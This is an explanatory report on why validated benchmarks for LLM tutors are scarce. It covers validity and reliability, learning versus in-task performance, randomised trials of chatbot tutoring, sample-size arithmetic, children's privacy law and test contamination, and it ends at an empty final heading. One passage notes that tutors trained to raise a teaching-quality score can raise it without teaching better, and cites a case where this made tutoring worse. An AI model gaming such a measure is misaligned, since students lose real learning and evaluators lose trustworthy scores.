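# Evaluating large language models for education: why validated benchmarks are scarce and what designs have been proposed

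## What would make a benchmark for an educational chatbot valid?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by predicting, from patterns in a vast body of writing, which words should come next. Chatbots built on LLMs now do three kinds of work in education. First, they tutor students by talking through problems with them. One example is Khanmigo, which the non-profit Khan Academy introduced in 2023. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, reports that such systems already reach millions of students. Second, they comment on student work. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) reports that roughly 7% of the 2,389 comments a model wrote about answers to statistics exams contained errors, from small technical slips to explanations that would mislead a student. Third, they produce teaching material. In *Evaluating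 Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), Google's LearnLM team had several models rewrite texts for a chosen school grade. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, missed the target by 0.99 of a grade on average.

A teacher can check a comment for errors, and software can estimate the reading level of a text. It is harder to tell whether a student learned anything, which is what a school most needs to know before it picks an LLM tutor (a model together with its instructions and any software around it). Buyers and developers usually compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The Learning Agency's *Educational AI Leaderboard* likens a benchmark to the SAT, the American college admissions test, with models in place of students. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon to measure, a task that stands in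 for it and a metric that turns answers into numbers. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one.

A benchmark score is an average over the test items, and on its own it supports a modest conclusion. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), that conclusion requires that the model did not see the items in training, that the items are independent draws from one population of questions, and that there are enough of them. Under these conditions, a model that gets 95% of 400 algebra questions right will get about 95% of similar questions right, give or take two percentage points. Any further conclusion needs extra assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M ∧ A → I, where a measurement M and assumptions A together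 yield an inference I.

Solving algebra problems is evidence that a chatbot can teach algebra only if the two abilities go together, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. Adak and colleagues point out that a model trained to be correct will usually give the full answer, whereas a good tutor often withholds it, asks a guiding question or points out the mistake. They cite work in which tutors tuned to answer directly scored high on task success but low on teaching quality. *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (2026) similarly distinguishes answering questions on a subject from choosing what a learner should study next. Exam scores can still rule out a model, since a tutor that gets the algebra wrong will pass on its errors, but a high score doesn't show that the model can teach.

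### Validity

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the standard reference on testing in the United States, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education publish it jointly. Under this definition, the same test can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another, as Sireci and Benítez (2023) explain in *Evidence for Test Validation*. Anyone who calls a benchmark "validated" therefore needs to specify what its scores are meant to show and how they will be used.

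Freiesleben and Zezulka propose stating the inference drawn from a benchmark score, listing the conditions it depends on, gathering evidence for and against each condition, and then narrowing the inference to what the evidence supports. For example, one might infer that thirteen-year-olds who practise algebra with the higher-scoring of two chatbot tutors will do better on a later test taken without the chatbot. This holds only if the benchmark's tasks resemble what thirteen-year-olds bring to a tutor and its scoring rewards replies that help them. If the only evidence comes from university students, the inference should be limited to university students.

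Testing specialists traditionally distinguish content, construct and predictive validity, though Sireci and Benítez follow the *Standards* in treating validity as one concept with several sources of evidence.

Content validity concerns whether a benchmark's tasks cover what they should. Sireci and Benítez describe an adult reading test for which experienced reading teachers used a six-point scale to rate how well each of 1,370 items measured its curriculum objective. Roughly three quarters reached the required median of 4, and the developers marked the rest for revision or removal. For a tutoring benchmark, teachers might ask whether the simulated or recorded students include one who types "idk" and one who only wants the answer. This check is inexpensive because it needs no learners, but without them, tasks that every expert approves can still fail to distinguish effective tutors from ineffective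 ones.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures its intended construct, a quality such as reading ability or good tutoring that cannot be observed directly. One way to check it is to see whether scores correlate more strongly with other measures of the same construct than with measures of different ones. In the same adult testing programme, 178 students also took a high school equivalency exam. Their two reading scores correlated at 0.73 and their two maths scores at 0.67, while correlations between reading and maths scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.50. This is the pattern we would expect if the tests measure two distinct skills.

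Benchmarks for language models often fail to distinguish the capabilities they are named for. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks with different capability labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", often ranked the models as similarly as benchmarks that shared a label. A tutoring benchmark could easily have the same problem. If it ranks models in the same order as a maths exam does, it may be measuring general ability rather than tutoring skill.

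The opposite failure is to measure only part of the construct. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, warns of this and recommends that researchers write down, before they build a test, how the construct should relate to simpler tasks and to neighbouring abilities. For example, they might expect good tutoring to relate strongly to spotting a student's error and less strongly to solving hard problems. The advice matters more for tutoring than for arithmetic because "good tutoring" has no single agreed meaning.

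Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later result that matters. To test it for LLM tutors, researchers would score several tutors on the benchmark, randomly assign students to them, and check whether students of the higher-scoring tutors do better afterwards. Each tutor counts as one data point in this comparison, so a trial of one tutor against ordinary homework provides only one, even with ten thousand students.

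Accurate prediction doesn't justify every use of a test. A school-readiness test may correctly predict which children will do well in kindergarten and still be a bad reason to turn away low scorers, who may gain the most from attending. Similarly, a benchmark could correctly identify the tutor that is best on average but mislead a school buying one for its weakest readers.

Reliability, a separate matter, is the extent to which a score stays the same when the rater, the sample of tasks or the occasion changes. If one teacher gives a tutor's reply 4 out of 5 and another gives it 2, the score depends heavily on who marked it. High reliability alone guarantees little, because a program that counted the question marks in a tutor's replies would give the same result every time. But low reliability limits how strongly a score can correlate with any other measure. In classical test theory, the maximum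 correlation is the square root of the reliability, so a score with a reliability of 0.64 cannot correlate with anything above 0.8.

### Three formulas

Learning gain is the improvement from a test before teaching to an unaided test (one taken without the chatbot) after it:

gain = score after − score before

Suppose a group of students averages 52 points on a test before using a chatbot tutor and 64 after. The 12-point gain includes whatever they learned from their ordinary lessons and from having taken the test before, so the evaluation needs a comparison group. If similar students without the tutor went from 52 to 60, the tutor added about 4 points, provided that students were randomly assigned to the two groups.

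Four points mean different things on different tests, and effect size puts them on a common scale by dividing by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread:

d = (mean of tutored group − mean of comparison group) / SD

With average final scores of 64 for tutored students and 60 for the comparison group, and a standard deviation of 16, the effect size is d = 4/16 = 0.25. If scores follow a bell curve, the average tutored student would score at about the 60th percentile of the comparison group.

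For agreement between raters, the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two teachers read 100 tutor replies and judge whether each one gives scaffolding, meaning temporary help that lets a student do what they could not yet do alone. Both say yes to 60 replies and no to 15, and they disagree on the other 25, so observed agreement is 0.75. One teacher said yes 70 times and the other 75 times, so by chance they would both say yes in 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525 of cases and both say no in 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075, for an expected agreement of 0.60. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375. It is much lower than 0.75 because chance alone would produce most of the observed agreement.

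### The chain from a scored reply to lasting learning

A benchmark that claims to identify tutors who help people learn has to support four statements:

1. Its scoring method gives a tutor's reply much the same score each time.
2. That score agrees with the judgement of expert teachers.
3. Students learn more from the tutors that experts judge to be better.
4. The learning lasts, and carries over to problems the students have not practised.

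Kappa helps with the first two statements, effect sizes on unaided tests with the third, and effect sizes on delayed tests and new problems with the last. Fewer published studies support the later statements. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of LLM tutoring by the strongest claim about learners that each could support. Of these, 76 (86.4%) had at least evidence on teaching quality, 27 (30.7%) showed some effect on behaviour or task results, 10 (11.4%) measured learning in real people, and one tested transfer to new material or retention after a delay. Adak and colleagues caution that these are not failure rates, because many of the papers deal with something else, such as how to simulate a student. Even among the 62 studies that built a tutor around an explicit teaching strategy, only 16.1% measured human learning.

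Even if separate studies supported every link in the chain, the whole chain might not hold. If a benchmark's scores correlate at 0.7 with expert judgement, and expert judgement correlates at 0.5 with learning, the correlation between the scores and learning can lie anywhere from about −0.27 to 0.97. The scores might match expert judgement only on features of a reply that don't help students, such as politeness. Validating the benchmark therefore requires comparing its scores with learning directly.

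A benchmark that is valid for comparing finished tutors may not be valid for training new ones. A tutor trained to raise a score can do so without teaching any better, and *The learner who does not learn* (2026) describes a case in which optimising a measure of teaching quality made the tutoring worse. By the logic of the *Standards*, each use needs its own evidence.

### How language-model benchmarks measure up

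Bean and colleagues give the best picture of how often benchmark builders attempt any of this. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and narrowed them to 2,189 with a keyword search. They then checked the screening decisions of a language model, GPT-4o mini, against human ones on a sample of 50, and used the model to cut the set to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these and kept 445.

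Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% had a definition of what they were meant to measure, though the reviewers classed nearly half of those definitions as contested. The reviewers counted 53.4% as having some evidence for construct validity, a loose standard that included cases in which the creators merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so for most of the others a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead reflects a real difference.

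Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they are more doubtful that its scores show logical reasoning. Their review's own coding also illustrates the reliability problem. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles, with an average kappa of 0.524. This was Brennan and Prediger's variant, which sets chance agreement by the number of answer options alone and would give the two teachers above 0.5 instead of 0.375. That is middling agreement for specialists working from a shared codebook, so the review's percentages are approximate. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, but nothing more recent suggests that validation has become common. Desai and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that few benchmarks, if any, had been validated for the construct they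 claim to measure.

Education has plenty of benchmarks, but the field lacks agreement on them. *OmniEdu* (2026) sorts the existing ones into tests of subject knowledge, curriculum understanding, and teaching, and lists several of each. Google's team wrote in 2025 that no widely recognised benchmark of AI for learning existed, and little has changed since. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) describes broadly accepted teaching principles and matching benchmarks as still in progress, and *TutorCaseBench* (2026) calls the criteria for judging AI tutors fragmented. The trade newsletter Edtech Insiders adds, in *New Tutoring Benchmarks Continue to Reveal Gaps in AI Models*, that most education companies do not try to test their products on benchmarks published by research groups.

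Evidence about learning itself is growing faster. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 papers with causal evidence on generative AI in education in its November review, up from 20 in March. Such studies can show whether a product helped a particular group of students, but they help validate a benchmark only if someone has also scored the same products on it.

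## Why is learning hard to define as an outcome for a chatbot?

Checking a benchmark against learning requires a definition of learning. Psychologists define it as a relatively permanent change in knowledge or skill, and distinguish it from performance, which is how well a person does during instruction. Performance is easy to see in finished exercises and correct answers, but according to *Learning versus performance* (2015), a review of the research, it is often an unreliable sign of learning. This decades-old distinction matters more with a chatbot, because a student can paste in a homework question and get a finished answer without understanding it.

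### Results with the tool and without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, and students worked on practice problems, then sat a closed-book exam without any device. Only the practice period differed between classes. Some classes used their textbooks and notes. Others used GPT Base, an interface much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model with extra instructions that included the correct solution and common mistakes, and told it to give hints but never the full answer.

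Students with only textbooks earned 28% of the marks on the practice problems. GPT Base raised this by about 14 percentage points (a 48% improvement) and GPT Tutor by about 36 (127%). On the exam, the textbook students averaged 32%. GPT Base students scored 5.4 points lower (17%, or about 0.2 SD), and GPT Tutor students scored 0.4 points lower, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. Judged by practice scores alone, both chatbots would have ranked well above the textbook, but neither beat it on the exam.

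Bastani and colleagues attribute the harm from GPT Base to students copying its answers. When they asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Where its reasoning was often wrong, students did worse on the practice problem but no worse than expected on the matching exam question. If they had studied the faulty solutions, they should have made the same errors on the exam. Students would still copy from a more accurate model. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor was given the solutions and withheld them from students, so the trial can't show which change protected them. Each exam question also closely resembled a practice problem from the same session, so the exam shows little about what students could do a month later or with unfamiliar problems.

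*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examined whether something similar happens in ordinary study, using records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The study compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require the student to manipulate a plot on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 26.9% among college students, 31.3% among high-school students and 9.0% among middle-school students, with no detectable change in the fifth grade.

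More than 400 American colleges also use an ALEKS test, sometimes supervised and sometimes not, to place new students in maths courses. About one question in thirty is chosen independently of the student's earlier answers, and Rismanchian and colleagues used these questions to look for changes in knowledge. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% on supervised tests but rose by 85% on unsupervised ones. A school that relied on the unsupervised scores would have concluded that students were improving at word problems when they were getting worse.

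The size of the supervised fall is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 44%. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* overstates it as a drop from about 80% correct to about 60%. Cutting the odds by a quarter would take 80% correct (odds of 4 to 1) to 75% (3 to 1). Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe AI use, and their study-time records and placement tests come from different groups of students. They infer AI use because study time fell mainly on problems that are easy to paste, and because the gap in response times disappeared under supervision. Other explanations would have to account for both facts.

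Many evaluations do not separate what students learn from how well they perform while using the chatbot. According to *The Wrong Test* (2026), a blog post on measuring learning, a meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues pooled 51 studies to estimate ChatGPT's effect on performance. Nine of these studies let students use ChatGPT during the test, nine clearly prohibited it, and 33 did not report whether they allowed it.

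Students who learn with a chatbot do not always do worse when tested without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. They randomly gave some students access to AI tools, while the others could still search the web. On an unaided test straight afterwards, students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD). A week later they were 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD, p ≈ 0.07).

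The later results also varied with how students had used AI. Of those who used it, 61% worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, 9% had it do the work, mainly by drafting the essay, and 27% did both. Students who had AI do the work scored 1.50 SD above students without AI on the first essay, but 0.14 SD below them a week later, when everyone wrote unaided. Students who only worked with AI scored 0.09 SD above those without it on the first essay and 0.23 SD above them on the second. If only the first essays had been graded, having AI do the work would have looked like the best way to use it. However, students chose how to use AI, so those who had it do the work may have differed from the others to begin with, and there were probably fewer than ten of them.

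It isn't clear why an ordinary chatbot reduced learning in Turkey and increased it at Middlebury. In their Stanford SCALE review, which counted 52 causal papers, Walker, Fesler and colleagues suggest that students may have used it to get answers in Turkey and explanations at Middlebury. They add that the tools, tasks and students differed.

### What an evaluator has to choose

Even when students are tested without the chatbot, an evaluator has to decide when to test them. Pan and Bjork (2020), in *Mental Model of Human Learning*, define retention as keeping knowledge and skills over weeks, months and years, so a test at the end of the lesson measures very little of it. Contractor and Reyes tested students again a week later. They paid students $50 for attending both sessions but only $5 for the first alone, and 97% came back. They did not announce the second test, and only 5% of students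 reported looking up the topic in between. Students who had been allowed AI broke the rules more often on the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cut the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session. Still, one week is short, and Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether gains from AI tools last in the long term.

The evaluator must also choose whether to test students on problems like those they practised or on new ones. Pan and Bjork use "transfer" for applying knowledge to situations that differ from those in training. The Turkish exam mostly measured success on familiar problem types. The second Middlebury essay asked a different question on the same topic, which is a modest test of transfer. A student who has memorised a procedure can pass a test of familiar problems, so a tutor that teaches only procedures can look as good as one that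 teaches understanding. But few tutors could affect scores within weeks on a test very different from the practice, so a result of zero would be weak evidence about which tutor is better.

Researchers can measure learning with a short test on exactly what students studied or with a standardised test. Contractor and Reyes call their effect large partly because Kraft's 2020 review of 747 randomised trials with standardised tests found a median effect of 0.10 SD. But their first test had five questions on a topic that students had just spent half an hour learning. A standardised test may cover a year of schoolwork, so the same half hour would barely change the score, and the comparison therefore favours the chatbot. A five-question test is also noisy, since one lucky guess adds 20 points. However, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found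 that the type of measurement made no statistically significant difference to the effects. This is only weak evidence that the choice of test doesn't matter, because a real difference can be hard to detect among studies that vary in so many other ways.

Test scores may also leave out effects that matter. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved their results in the short term, but without it they did worse and were more likely to give up. A test taken today can't measure the future learning people lose by giving up early. Other researchers use self-regulation, meaning planning and managing one's own study, as an outcome. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that AI mentoring can support it when the AI is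 not allowed to supply answers. Contractor and Reyes also measured enjoyment, which was 11% higher with AI access, and OpenAI has listed outcomes to track in everyday use. Measuring more outcomes gives a fuller picture, but evaluators must then decide how to judge a tutor that raises test scores and lowers persistence.

Finally, the result depends on what the evaluator compares the chatbot with. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in four areas of maths. Those who saw hints written by ChatGPT gained 17%, against 1.85% for those with no help. They also gained more than people who saw hints written by human tutors, but that difference was not statistically significant. A developer could truthfully advertise the first comparison, but the second is more relevant to a school that already has good written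 hints. The Turkish trial compared the chatbot with a textbook and notes, the Middlebury study with the ordinary web, and Google's trials on the maths platform Eedi with both pre-written hints and human tutors. Effect sizes from these studies therefore can't be compared directly.

### An invented example

Suppose researchers randomly assign fourteen-year-olds to learn percentages with Tutor A, Tutor B or a textbook. Tutor A shows a full worked solution as soon as a student asks, while Tutor B asks the student to try a step first. The figures below are invented, and the groups are large enough that we can ignore chance.

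| Outcome | Tutor A | Tutor B | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems, with the tool (out of 100) | 88 | 71 | 58 |
| Unaided test the same day, familiar problems | 72 | 66 | 64 |
| Unaided test four weeks later, new problems | 52 | 60 | 55 |
| Students who would use it again | 81% | 57% | 40% |

If the standard deviation on both unaided tests is 16, Tutor A's effect is (72 − 64)/16 = 0.50 on the same-day test and (52 − 55)/16, or about −0.19, four weeks later. Tutor B's effect is about 0.13 on the same-day test and 0.31 four weeks later. Tutor A's students could follow the worked steps on the day of the lesson, while Tutor B's students had practised finding the steps themselves.

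If a fourth group did no practice and averaged 47 on the later test, Tutor A's effect relative to that group would be (52 − 47)/16, or about 0.31. The same tutor on the same test can therefore look helpful or harmful, depending on the comparison group. A benchmark that ranked Tutor A above Tutor B would appear valid when checked against the same-day test but misleading when checked against the later test.

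### What is different about a chatbot

These choices arise for any teaching method, but a chatbot adds difficulties of its own. A textbook chapter is the same for every student and a course has a set number of lessons, but what a chatbot teaches and how much students use it can vary from one student to the next. About 30% of the Middlebury students who were free to use AI did not use it, so Contractor and Reyes calculated two effects. Permission to use AI raised scores on the first test by 7.2 points. Actual use raised them by 10.4 points among students who used it because they were allowed to. A college deciding whether to permit chatbots needs the first figure, while a developer improving one may be more interested in the second.

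Contractor and Reyes fixed the study time at 35 minutes to measure how much students learn from a given amount of study. Outside a laboratory, students can stop when the homework is done. Suppose a chatbot helps a student learn 20% more per minute but the student studies for half as long. The student then learns 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 times as much, or 40% less. An experiment would show a benefit if it fixed the study time and harm if it let students leave early.

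Students also decide what to ask for, and guidance can change that. Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments in which researchers steered some learners towards using the same AI tool for support, for example with a tutoring prompt or a requirement to take notes. In four of them, later test scores rose by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In the other two, neither a more structured tutor nor written guidance produced a clear gain. A measured effect therefore depends on the model, its instructions and its users' habits, so the same model may have a different effect in another school.

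The same chatbot can serve a ten-year-old doing fractions and a law student revising contracts. Developers of fraction software can test fractions, but evaluators of a general chatbot have to choose which subjects and ages to sample. Averages can hide large differences. In the ALEKS data, for example, study time fell sharply in high school and college but hardly at all in the fifth grade. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continuously updated meta-analysis on maths, lists further reasons for effects to vary, including how long students use the AI and whether they work alone or with a teacher. Word problems, for instance, may suit a language model better than geometry, which depends on diagrams.

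Students can't reliably report whether a chatbot helped them learn. In the Turkish trial, GPT Base students did worse on the exam without believing that they had learned less, and GPT Tutor students thought they had done significantly better when they had not. Middlebury students who had not been allowed AI guessed that it would have raised their later test scores by 25.5 points, over six times the measured 3.9. Those who had been allowed it guessed 3.0, so experience may correct the belief in some settings. Walker and colleagues found that students often report better experiences with AI without learning more. Ratings and repeat visits can help a developer judge whether a product is pleasant to use, but they don't measure learning as a test does.

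### Letting schools define the outcome

Because outcomes are so contested, one proposal is for each school to define its own. *Measuring Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2025), a report from the American education non-profit Bellwether, recommends logic models, which set out how a programme is supposed to produce its results. A logic model lists inputs (staff, money and the tool), activities (what people do with the tool), outputs (immediate counts, such as minutes of use) and outcomes (later changes in students or teachers). For an AI maths tutor, better numerical fluency would be an outcome.

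Bellwether illustrates the method with an invented school whose new teachers spend too long writing lesson plans of uneven quality. Before buying an AI planning tool, the head asks teachers how long they spend on planning and has department chairs rate sample lessons. The inputs are the tool and the time to learn it, the activity is writing plans with it, and the outputs include the number of good plans. The outcomes are lessons at least as good as before, better material for students with disabilities, and teachers who stay in their jobs. The head must state these expectations in advance, which makes it harder to treat a high number of logins as success.

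In a hostile review of Bellwether's work for the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado Boulder, Robinson (2025) agrees that login counts are poor evidence of learning and that schools are vulnerable to marketing. But he argues that logic models assume that a tool leads directly to a result, which suits schools badly because many causes interact there and conditions change. He also says they assume that the tool is a sensible response to the problem. His most useful objection is that they omit "dark logic", the unintended harms that a programme can cause. He criticises Bellwether for not explaining how it chose its interviewees or analysed the interviews, and calls the result "sophisticated marketing disguised as policy guidance".

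That verdict is too harsh, since Bellwether does warn that some tools raise short-term performance at the expense of understanding. Yet its sample metrics support Robinson's point about harm. Its effectiveness measures include independent trials and gains on validated tests, but also the share of students who reach proficiency within the platform and how likely students and teachers are to recommend the product. The ALEKS and Turkish results show how proficiency within the platform could rise while knowledge falls, and how recommendations might not reflect the harm. A school could improve its logic model by adding a line for what might go wrong, such as "students copy answers and stop practising", and pairing it with a supervised test some weeks later. Robinson offers no alternative way to measure learning.

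Local definitions also create a problem for benchmarks. If one school wants higher exam marks and another wants students who persist with hard problems, they may be right to prefer different tutors, and no single ranking can serve both. Bellwether notes that the difficulty varies by subject matter. American states have written standards for what students should know in maths at each grade, so tests aligned with those standards give evaluators a common target. Engagement has no agreed definition. It can mean attendance, a sense of belonging or mental effort, and evaluators could measure it by anything from time on task to note-taking.

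## Why has no accepted benchmark emerged?

No benchmark for LLM tutors has won general acceptance, partly because people disagree over what counts as learning. Even a group that agreed on which outcome to measure would lack much of what it needs to build a benchmark, and the companies that could afford to help have little reason to.

### Children's data

Benchmark builders in other fields can often collect tasks from the web. For example, MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, draws on existing exams, and SWE-bench, a test of programming, draws on the code-sharing site GitHub. The web has no comparable source of classroom talk, which Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, attribute largely to laws that protect children's privacy.

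Two American laws matter most. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers education records and, according to *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), allows the release of de-identified records only when there is no reasonable basis to think that they could identify a student. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires websites to get parents' consent before collecting or sharing personal information from children under 13. In 2025 its regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, began to require separate consent for passing such information to third parties. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *New COPPA Obligations for AI Technologies Collecting Data from Children* (2025), the regulator's commentary applies this requirement to data shared for training or developing AI. Most companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply. A company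 would therefore probably have to ask parents again before giving a benchmark builder its tutor's conversations with ten-year-olds, unless it first removed everything that could identify a child.

Stronger privacy protection usually makes data less useful for analysis. Removing personal details from maths transcripts is difficult because a number might be a child's age or part of the problem, and software that deletes too many numbers makes the lesson impossible to follow.

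Open data is slowly growing. *Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)* (2026) introduces an open collection of tutoring data and calls the lack of large open datasets a longstanding bottleneck. The Learning Agency has published PERSUADE, which it describes as the largest public collection of essays by middle-school and high-school students. The essays are labeled for how well each part supports the argument. Essays and transcripts show what students and tutors wrote or said, but a benchmark builder also needs to know which teaching worked.

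Hardy and Kim know of only two datasets that link classroom interactions to both expert ratings of the teaching and students' later gains. Both come from large American projects, the MET Project and the National Center for Teacher Effectiveness (NCTE) study, and only the NCTE data are public. The NCTE data cover fourth- and fifth-grade maths, so researchers can't use them to validate a measure of teaching in secondary science or in Spanish. They also record human teachers in front of whole classes, which differs from a chatbot helping one student.

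### Expert time

Without learning data, benchmark builders usually fall back on expert judgement, which takes a lot of time. For GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare the work of AI models with that of professionals, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model produced three outputs for each of 220 tasks, and three people graded each output, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. That comes to roughly 2,000 hours of expert time for each model, or less where a grader ranked several models' work at once.

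Two experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with the experts almost as often, 66% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

A tutor's reply is quicker to read than a financial report, but teachers probably agree less about when to give a hint than accountants do about what makes a good spreadsheet. The NCTE project employed 63 raters for one of its two rubrics, chose them for their expertise in maths teaching, and certified and regularly recalibrated them. Hardy and Kim still list disagreement between raters as a limitation of such data. Averaging scores from more raters reduces the noise, but it costs more and doesn't correct a mistaken idea of good teaching that the raters share.

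### Leaked questions

A benchmark score predicts little if the model saw the questions in training, a problem known as contamination. Any benchmark question published on the web may end up in the training data of later models.

The usual defence is to keep test items private. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) released only 150 of the 1,490 tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional computer work, and plan to move private tasks into the public set as they retire old ones. The Learning Agency asks for private test sets on its leaderboard, which covers essay scoring and the detection of maths misconceptions. Test sets can be hard to keep private, though. A reader commented on the leaderboard's page that both of its test sets seemed to be available on GitHub.

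Keeping tasks secret also prevents teachers outside the project from checking whether the tasks resemble what students ask. A benchmark that keeps retiring tasks also needs new ones, which in education means collecting more data from children. Still, contamination is probably the easiest of these problems to solve, since exam boards have long written new papers every year and the main obstacle is money.

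### How many students a comparison needs

A trial of two tutors has to be large enough to tell a real difference from chance. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that truly exists, and accept a 5% risk of finding one that doesn't. For two groups of equal size, the number of students needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect size, 1.96 is the number of standard errors a result must exceed to be significant at the 5% level, and 0.84 is the extra margin needed for 80% power. For d = 0.10, the median effect in Kraft's review of education trials, this gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.10², or about 1,570 students per group. Two competent tutors may well differ by less than a typical programme differs from ordinary teaching. Because the formula divides by d², detecting a difference of 0.05 SD would take four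 times as many students, or about 6,280 per group.

The formula assumes that researchers assign students one by one. Schools often assign whole classes instead, and students in the same class tend to have similar scores because they share a teacher. Each additional classmate therefore adds less information than a student from elsewhere. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

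where m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With classes of 25 and ρ = 0.15, a plausible value chosen for illustration, the multiplier is 4.6. Each tutor then needs about 7,200 students, or 289 classes.

A benchmark has to rank many models. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two false differences on average. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 45, which raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.26.

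| Design, for a difference of 0.10 SD | Students per tutor | Students for ten tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Students assigned one by one | 1,570 | 15,700 |
| Whole classes assigned | 7,200 | 72,000 |
| One by one, corrected for 45 comparisons | 3,370 | 33,700 |
| Whole classes, corrected for 45 comparisons | 15,500 | 155,000 |

A pretest that explains half the variation in later scores roughly halves the number of students needed. The number falls much further if the effect is larger. Detecting the 0.28 SD that Contractor and Reyes found on their same-day test takes only 200 students per group, or 2,000 for ten tutors without the correction. But a same-day test may rank tutors wrongly, as in the hypothetical case of Tutor A.

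Even a successful trial of ten tutors would provide little evidence about whether a benchmark predicts learning, because it would have only ten data points. If the benchmark's scores correlated at 0.7 with the measured learning gains, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation would run from about 0.13 to 0.92. A benchmark with a true correlation of 0.13 would be nearly useless for choosing a tutor.

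Models also change while a trial is running. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark of office work, tested GPT-5 and four numbered successors, up to GPT-5.5, in May 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5 the previous summer. A year-long school trial of GPT-5 that began in September 2025 would have ended with a model at least four releases out of date.

If a trial showed that a benchmark's scores track learning, a school could use the benchmark to judge a new model within days, without recruiting another 1,570 students. This is the best argument for having a benchmark. The scores would have to keep tracking learning for models built after the trial, though, and researchers would need to recheck that periodically with smaller studies.

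### Models, products and curricula

Christie, Moreau-Pernet and colleagues point out in *FlexEval* that educational products often add their own instructions, further training and filters against harmful content to a model, while most evaluations test the model without them. A benchmark score for GPT-4 alone could not have shown that only one of the two GPT-4 chatbots in the Turkish trial would harm exam results.

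How much the software and instructions added to a model matter probably depends on the task. Sun and colleagues compared models and the software that runs them, and found that the choice of model produced about three times as much variation in scores as the choice of software. But their tasks involved finishing a piece of work, where a more capable model has an obvious advantage. Whether a tutor withholds an answer may depend on a few lines of instructions. Testing products takes those instructions into account, but companies can change them at any time without announcing it.

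Covering different curricula adds more work. A benchmark for five subjects, twelve grades and three languages has 180 combinations to cover, and more if countries teach the same topic at different ages or by different methods. Christie and colleagues note that the right length for a reply also varies, since a tutor on WhatsApp should write short messages and one that comments on essay drafts should write longer ones. Benchmark builders therefore tend to choose a narrow area, such as primary-school maths in English, and schools can't assume that the resulting rankings apply to other subjects, ages or languages.

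### Who has a reason to build one

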